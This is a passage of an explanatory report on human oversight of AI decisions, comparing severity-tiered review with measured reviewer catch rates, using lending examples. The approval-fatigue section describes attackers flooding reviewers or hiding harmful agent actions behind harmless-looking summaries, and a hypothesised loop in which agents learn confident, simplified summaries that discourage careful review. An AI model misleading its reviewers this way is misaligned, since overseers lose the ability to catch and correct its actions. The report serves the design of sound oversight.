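A supporter of severity tiers can accept much of this. Green's proposal also singles out high-stakes decisions, but it requires evidence for them instead of an added reviewer. The highest tier can also exclude AI altogether, so a tiered system doesn't have to use a reviewer to excuse a bad tool. Green's evidence dates from 2022 or earlier and mostly concerns older predictive tools. The loan studies in the first section also show that some reviewers add value. Still, an organisation that requires a reviewer for serious decisions without checking whether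 the reviewer helps has no good answer to Green's criticism.

### Severity is hard to rate in advance

In 2026, within two years of publishing the AI Act, the EU had to revise its classification of AI systems. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component" because the original risked classing too many systems as high-risk. It also banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent, citing technological and social developments since the Act's adoption. If lawmakers with years to consult experts overestimated some harms and underestimated others, a lender that spends an afternoon ranking harms in a spreadsheet will probably make both errors too.

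The same decision can also have different consequences for different people. A refused loan may delay one applicant's new delivery van and force another to close their business. When an AI agent does a task, steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. An agent might copy customer records into a temporary folder, which seems safe, and later publish everything in the folder. Someone who rated each step separately could miss the danger until the last one.

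Organisations may also deliberately rate harms too low, because they pay for the reviews. The AI Act's exception for systems without significant risk creates a similar incentive, since the supplier assesses the risk.

The lender can partly manage these problems. It can rate the worst plausible error instead of the typical one, and move a case up a tier when the file shows the applicant has more at stake than usual. It can also involve customers or an outside expert in the ratings and revise them after complaints. For agents, the safest rule is to require approval for anything not on the permitted list. But if the lender moves every doubtful decision up a tier, its reviewers will soon have more cases than they can read properly.

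### Small harms add up

A type of decision that does little harm each time can do more harm in total than a more serious type. Suppose the lender makes 300,000 late-fee decisions a year and gets 2 percent of them wrong, at a cost of €20 per error. It also refuses 2,000 business loans a year and gets 5 percent of those wrong, at a cost of €1,000 per error. The late-fee errors cost €120,000 a year, and the loan errors cost €100,000.

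| Decision | Errors a year | Cost per error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fee | 6,000 | €20 | €120,000 |
| Refused business loan | 100 | €1,000 | €100,000 |

A reviewer sees every refusal, but most of the late fees go through unchecked, even though they cost customers more in total. Automated demands for money can do harm on a large scale, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did.

Supporters of severity tiers could fairly reply that the totals aren't morally equivalent, because most people can absorb a €20 mistake, while €1,000 could ruin a struggling business. But that doesn't justify ignoring the fees, and monitoring them by sampling takes little work. If the lender checked one late fee in every 1,000, it would make 300 checks a year and could expect to find about six errors. If most of the errors came from the same fault, such as the system misreading a payment date, fixing it would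 help thousands of customers whose fees nobody had checked. The lender should also consider the yearly total when choosing the tier, so that a small but very common error gets a larger sample.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people who must approve many actions stop paying attention to what they are approving. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both Anthropic and Perplexity regard it as a central weakness of asking users for permission. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by flooding a reviewer with requests or hiding a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

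*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. In its example, one reviewer gets five requests and reads each carefully, while another gets hundreds of routine requests and, by the three-hundredth, approves a malicious action without noticing.

In a hypothetical example of how this can happen, an agent proposes 300 actions, 10 of which would do damage, and a filter ranks all 300 by how serious they look.

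| Actions sent for approval | Harmful actions among them | Reviewer's catch rate | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 most serious | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| The 60 most serious | 8 | 80% | 6.4 |
| All 300 | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |

Asking the reviewer about 60 actions works best in this example. But if the reviewer still caught 70 percent of harmful actions after 300 requests, it would be best to ask about everything, which would stop seven harmful actions. The number of actions to send therefore depends on how quickly the reviewer tires, which severity ratings don't measure.

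Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that supervising AI gradually weakens the attention and expertise that supervision requires. They point out that the person approving an agent's actions is often the one who wants the task finished, which gives them a reason to click "approve". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that make careful review less likely.

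Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and the evidence for the broader claim is uneven. Some of it is users' own accounts. The research described earlier, on doctors' skills and on approvals of AI-written code, was inconclusive. The feedback loop they warn of is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

Anthropic data cited in the Singapore Consensus suggest that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. These users may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong. That could work well for mistakes that unfold slowly, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes a second, particularly if most users watch their agents as rarely as the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed.

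Fatigue is a reason to keep the upper tiers small. Software can check some things before a person reviews an action, such as whether a backup exists or a payment is within its limit. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest grouping related actions, enforcing breaks and sharing long tasks between several people. A second reviewer should be someone who doesn't benefit from approval. The organisation should reserve that check for very few actions, because it takes up a second person's attention.

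## Comparing and combining the two approaches

A lender needs both severity ratings and test results to decide whether a review is worth having, because the ratings only show roughly what a mistake would cost and the test results only show how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

### The value of reviewing one case

On average, reviewing one recommendation is worth

$$V = p\,h\,L-(1-p)\,f\,C-t$$

where $p$ is the AI's error rate, $h$ is the reviewer's catch rate and $L$ is the loss when a wrong recommendation takes effect. The false override rate is $f$, the loss from overriding a correct recommendation is $C$, and $t$ is the cost of the review itself. The first term is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and the second is the loss that the reviewer causes. Severity ratings supply $L$ and $C$, and tests supply $h$ and $f$.

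| | High severity | High severity, fewer false overrides | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate ($p$) | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Catch rate ($h$) | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Loss from an uncorrected error ($L$) | £50,000 | £50,000 | £200 |
| False override rate ($f$) | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Loss from a false override ($C$) | £20,000 | £20,000 | £100 |
| Cost of review ($t$) | £5 | £5 | £5 |
| Loss prevented per case | £300 | £300 | £7.00 |
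| Loss caused per case | £392 | £98 | £1.90 |
| **Value of review per case** | **−£97** | **+£197** | **+£0.10** |

The stakes are identical in the first two columns, so a policy based on severity alone would require review in both, even though one team of reviewers loses £97 a case and the other gains £197. Test results alone would also mislead, because the low-severity team catches more than twice the share of the AI's errors that either other team does, but its work is worth only 10p a case.

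If the low-severity team kept its rates on high-severity decisions, it would be worth £303 a case. Catch rates often don't carry over to a different kind of case, so the lender should test the team on high-severity cases before moving anyone.

The high-severity review breaks even at a false override rate of about 1.5 percent, which is hard to measure. If a team overrides one of 200 correct recommendations in a test, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.1 to 2.8 percent, so the lender still doesn't know whether the review does more good than harm. With three false overrides in 600 correct recommendations, the upper limit would fall just below 1.5 percent. A test designed only to measure the catch rate would probably include far too few correct recommendations.

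The formula has limits. It assumes that an override always replaces a wrong answer with the right one, and it counts a £50,000 loss the same whether it falls on a bank or a family. It also treats the length of a review as fixed, although reviewers can spend more time on cases where more is at stake.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models how long a person should spend checking an AI's draft. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it leads to 600 minutes of work later. The best checking time is then about four minutes if 2 percent of drafts contain an error, and 12 minutes if 10 percent do. If a missed error led to ten times as much work, the best checking time for a draft with a 2 percent chance of error would be about 16 minutes.

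In the original example, checking is not worth the reviewer's time when the AI's error rate is below 0.85 percent. Above that rate, if the reviewer checks for the ideal time, about 0.85 percent of all drafts still go out with an error however good the AI is, because a better AI justifies less checking, so improving the AI makes the work faster but not more accurate. This result is theoretical and assumes the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. Lijo tested what happens when the reviewer is given the wrong rate, using an AI reviewer rather than people. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it missed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none.

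### Strengths and weaknesses side by side

| | Severity tiers | Measured calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A list of decisions and the harm each could do | Hundreds of cases with reference answers |
| Speed | Ready before the AI makes its first recommendation | Days for an offline test, often months for seeded cases |
| Cost | Cheap to set up, but useless reviews can continue for years | Expensive to set up, but can expose useless reviews |
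| Gaming | Managers can rate harms too low to avoid reviews | Assessors can choose easy errors, and reviewers can look for seeds |
| Rare catastrophes | Requires review, but doesn't show that it works | Too few errors to measure |
| Fairness | The same review for everyone who faces the same decision | Can reveal that reviewers protect some groups worse than others |
| Legal certainty | An auditor can check compliance from the log | Passing a test depends partly on chance |

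Testing recovers its cost much faster where the stakes are high. A test with 100 wrong and 600 correct recommendations costs £3,500 in reviewers' time at £5 a case, plus the experts' time to settle the answers. If it reveals that a high-severity review loses £97 a case, the lender recovers the £3,500 within 40 cases of stopping or fixing the review. If it instead reveals that the low-severity team's catch rate is 60 percent, that review loses 90p a case, and recovering the £3,500 takes about 3,900 cases. However, high-severity decisions tend to be rarer, so tests of them are often the hardest to assemble.

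Each approach can be unfair in a different way. Under severity tiers, two loan applicants get the same review, but the reviewer may catch 70 percent of the AI's errors about established shops and only 40 percent of its errors about new ones, a gap that only measurement would show. If a lender uses measurement to send only some cases to reviewers, an applicant whom the AI wrongly refuses with great confidence may never get a human review.

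Tiers have a clearer advantage on legal certainty, since a firm can check its own records to see whether it followed the procedure. If the law instead required reviewers to catch at least 75 of 100 test errors, a team with a true catch rate of 75 percent would fail nearly half the time.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of the evidence, is a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

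The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One of the pooled studies used the same set-up for several tasks. In classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

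Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analyze 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and find much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain some mistakes.

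In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in most oversight. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Neither analysis weighs mistakes by the harm they do, so neither shows that review is a bad idea where errors are expensive. If the high-severity reviewers had a false override rate of 1 percent, they would catch about six errors in every 1,000 cases and wrongly override about ten correct recommendations. Accuracy would fall, but the review would still gain £99 a case.

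### Sending the uncertain cases to people

One way to divide the work is for the AI to decide the cases it is confident about and for people to decide the rest. Computer scientists have studied this extensively. In *AI, Meet Human*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from ordinary oversight, in which a person accepts or rejects each prediction.

The economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested the idea in two stages in their working paper *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (revised August 2026). In the first stage, 1,501 Americans recruited online each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could look things up, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer. For each statement, they saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities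 to match how often such statements were true.

The researchers then compared people with the AI at each level of confidence. When the AI gave a statement a 50 percent probability of being true, people were right 62 percent of the time, while the AI's answer was no better than chance. But when the probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people would have been right more often if they had followed the AI. They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 100 percent than when it gave 50 percent.

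From this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues predicted how accurate five policies would be, and then tested all five on new participants, who made 80,000 judgements:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
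| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities (low, middling or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time. Sending uncertain cases to people was therefore more accurate than either full automation or having people decide everything. It also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 to 20 seconds.

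Showing people the AI's probability in the uncertain cases made no significant difference to their accuracy, so an organisation can use those cases to measure its reviewers' unaided judgement. But it should also test them with the AI. People with the AI correctly judged 73 percent of the statements it considered probably false, whereas predictions based only on their unaided performance would have put this at 61 percent.

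People ignored good advice mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement. In the study's model, correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1 points. An earlier study of professional radiologists found the reverse, so the same remedy may not suit both groups.

The advantage of involving people shrank when Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol was right 86.4 percent of the time on its own. The best policy would still send people 13.9 percent of the statements, but this would improve accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Having people decide everything with Sol's help would lower accuracy to 83.0 percent. These estimates assume that people respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the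 old one's. Sol may also be more accurate than its score, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

Whether 0.4 points is negligible depends on the stakes. It means four more correct decisions in every 1,000 cases. If each of those decisions saves £200, the benefit averages 80p per case, while reviewing 13.9 percent of cases at £5 each costs an average of 70p per case. If each saves £50,000, the benefit averages £200 per case.

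### Different thresholds for different stakes

The statements in that experiment were politically neutral, and both kinds of mistake counted equally. In most organisations, the confidence at which a case goes to a reviewer should depend on severity. Setting the value of review to zero gives the chance of error above which a case is worth reviewing:

$$p^*=\frac{fC+t}{hL+fC}$$

For the low-severity decisions in the earlier example, the threshold is 4.9 percent. For the high-severity decisions, it is 2.6 percent if the false override rate is 2 percent, and 0.7 percent if the false override rate is 0.5 percent.

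This can make review beneficial even when reviewing every case would do harm on average. Suppose that a fifth of the high-severity cases have an 8 percent chance of error and the rest have a 0.5 percent chance, so the average is still 2 percent. The team with the 2 percent false override rate gains £827 on each of the riskier cases it reviews and loses £328 on each of the others. Averaged over all these cases, the team loses £97 per case if it reviews every one, but gains £165 per case if it reviews only the riskier fifth.

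This works only if the AI's confidence separates the two groups. Otherwise, confident mistakes go through unreviewed. The accounting firm's routing system would have missed nearly a third of the corrections this way. Even in the example, four errors in every 1,000 cases would go unreviewed, at a cost of £200,000. A sensible lender would look for cheaper ways to catch these, such as an automatic check for missing documents, and have people check some of the unreviewed cases.

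In a simulation of errors in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, more jurisdictions reached the target when ordinary review was added to the review of cases flagged by an AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reports that if the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions would reach the target by reviewing only flagged cases and 25 by adding ordinary review. The results also depended on the reviewers' skill. When reviewers corrected only 60 percent of the real errors that the AI flagged, the figures were 17 and 24. When they corrected all of them, the figures were 21 and 27.

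### Reviewing only a sample

Where a decision doesn't justify a review of every case, people can check a sample afterwards. The EDPS warns that this finds mistakes only after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. It sets four conditions:

- The sample should represent different groups well enough to reveal whether the system treats some of them worse.
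- The sampling rate should rise for cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.
- The findings should lead to changes in the system and in reviewers' training.
- The organisation should be open about how it chooses the sample.

The condition about groups is easy to fail by accident. In a random sample of 300 late fees, a group that makes up 2 percent of customers will contribute about six cases. Even if the AI were wrong in 10 percent of that group's cases, a sample of six would contain no errors more than half the time. The lender could instead check 100 cases from the group and adjust for the extra cases when it calculates the overall error rate.

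### Second reviewers who share a blind spot

Adding a second reviewer seems an obvious response to a low catch rate. As with the two people who check a face match, two reviewers who each catch 70 percent of errors will together catch 91 percent if their misses are unrelated, but fewer if they tend to miss the same things. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for two AI models, and it applies equally to people. If the reviewers' miss rates are $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then

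$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)}\sqrt{m_2(1-m_2)}$$

| Correlation between misses | Errors that at least one reviewer catches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 80.5% |
| 0.8 | 74% |
| 1 | 70% |

The lender can give both reviewers the same 100 seeded errors and count how many they both miss, so it doesn't have to estimate the correlation.

Adding a second reviewer can make review less valuable. Suppose either of two reviewers can override a recommendation, and each has a catch rate of 30 percent and a false override rate of 0.5 percent on the high-severity decisions. One reviewer alone is worth £197 a case. If their mistakes are unrelated, the pair is worth £304. But if the correlation between their misses is 0.8 and their false overrides remain unrelated, the pair is worth £136, because the second reviewer adds few catches and nearly doubles the false overrides.

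It can be better for the second person to check only the first one's overrides. The team that loses £97 a case because it overrides 2 percent of correct recommendations would lose £276 a case if a second reviewer with the same rates could also override, even if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. If the second person instead looks only at the overrides, upholds 90 percent of the justified ones and reverses 75 percent of the unjustified ones, the review is worth about £167 a case. The second person then sees only 26 of every 1,000 cases.

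Reviewers may also make less effort when they know someone else is checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this in two experiments on searching images for rare targets. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with the members of each pair searching one after the other. When the second person couldn't see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort, and pairs found more targets than individuals but also raised more false alarms. When the second person could see the marks, they spent less time searching. They found about as many targets as the first person and raised fewer false alarms, and pairs still found more targets than individuals. This suggests hiding the first decision to catch more errors and showing it to weed out false overrides.

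An AI system could act as the second reviewer, but choosing one from a different developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and measured their judgements from their internal activity as well as their answers. On one internal measure, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. The share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and on another internal measure it rose slightly. The accuracy of each model mattered at least as much as the difference between them.

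The reviewer and the AI can also share blind spots. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. A radiologist's general accuracy may therefore overstate how many of the AI's mistakes they would catch.

### A combined design

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the form of oversight to the stakes, with a person reviewing each case that exceeds a certain value or concerns vulnerable people. A combined design also specifies how well the review has to work.

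Severity sets two things in advance. One is the minimum level of review, such as "a person sees every account freeze before it takes effect". The other is a limit on how many wrong decisions may get through. If the limit is a share $m$ of all cases, the required catch rate is

$$h_{\text{required}}=1-\frac{m}{p}$$

The measurements determine what the lender has to do to meet the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5 percent, each reviewer catches 70 percent of errors, and the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.5. A pair of reviewers then catches 80.5 percent of errors.

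| AI's error rate | Required catch rate | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | Uses one reviewer |
| 2% | 75% | Adds a second reviewer |
| 4% | 87.5% | Halts automation, since even a pair falls short |

The lender should also check that the arrangement still has a positive value after accounting for false overrides, because a team could meet any required catch rate by overriding nearly everything.

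Halting automation means that the AI's recommendations stop taking effect until either the AI or the human review improves. In the meantime, people can decide without the AI if tests show that they do better that way, or the lender can postpone decisions that can wait. It is best to settle beforehand who can order a halt and what result will end it, because managers with a growing backlog will be tempted to dispute the results.

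Organizations can also use measured scores to assign cases to reviewers. The officer who catches the most forged accounts should get the cases where forgery is likely, until the workload starts to lower their catch rate. Good scores on easy cases shouldn't make up for poor scores on serious ones. For this reason, Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes separate pass marks for critical errors and applies them to the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. Under such a rule, a team that needs a 75 percent catch rate would have to catch 83 of 100 test errors.

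To keep the figures up to date, the lender can record Lonkar's four outcomes: the reviewer corrected an error, accepted an error, changed a correct output or referred an unclear case to someone else. If it has reference answers, the lender can use the first three to calculate the error rate, catch rate and false override rate.

The design needs a way to reduce review as well as increase it. In this example, the lender could switch from reviewing every case to checking a sample once the AI's error rate was shown to be below 0.5 percent. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 600 rechecked recommendations with no errors. The lender could then return to full review after any major update to the AI.

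A minimum level of review can do harm if nobody enforces the other half of the design. The team that loses £97 a case satisfies a rule that a person must see every case. If the law requires a reviewer, the lender can't just remove that team, but it can have a second person check its overrides or send it only the cases where its review helps.

### When calibration can't be measured

Some decisions are too rare to test, and others have no answer that experts would agree on. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for evaluating AI agents before deployment, treats the success rate of human review as either a quantity to measure or an assumption to state openly. Stating the assumption at least lets readers ask whether it is plausible.

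Suppose that one recommendation in 20,000 would cause a £10 million loss, and that the other costs are the same as for the high-severity decisions. With a false override rate of 0.5 percent, review saves money if reviewers would catch at least 21 percent of these errors. With a rate of 2 percent, they would have to catch at least 81 percent. The lender will never see enough of these errors to measure the catch rate, but it can estimate the false override rate well from its ordinary log, because if nearly all recommendations are correct, nearly all overrides are false. To judge whether reviewers would catch enough errors, the lender can ask people who know the work whether the file would contain any sign of the error and whether a reviewer would have time to notice it.

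A tester can sometimes find mistakes without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give AI models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the reverse. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Nobody seems to have tried this on human reviewers, but a lender could do so by planting an old application twice, several weeks apart, once with a recommendation to approve and once with a recommendation to refuse. If a reviewer accepts both recommendations for 12 of 100 applications, they have accepted at least 12 wrong recommendations, and their catch rate on this test is at most 88 percent. The true rate may be much lower, since a reviewer can be consistently wrong. The method suits clear-cut cases better than borderline ones, where either answer might be defensible.

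If none of this gives a usable figure, it is safer to make mistakes less harmful than to rely on reviewers catching them. The lender can cap the amount at stake, delay the effects or offer a quick appeal to someone who wasn't involved. For AI agents, making actions reversible is often not enough. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed tasks and found that restoring the agent to its state before the mistake would have been enough in only 35. In many of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

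A lender may still want a person to hear from a family before repossessing their home, even with no evidence that this prevents errors. But the lender shouldn't count that conversation as a safeguard when deciding whether the AI is safe enough to use. If the AI would be too dangerous without a reviewer, and nobody can show that the reviewer catches its mistakes, the lender shouldn't use the AI for repossession decisions.
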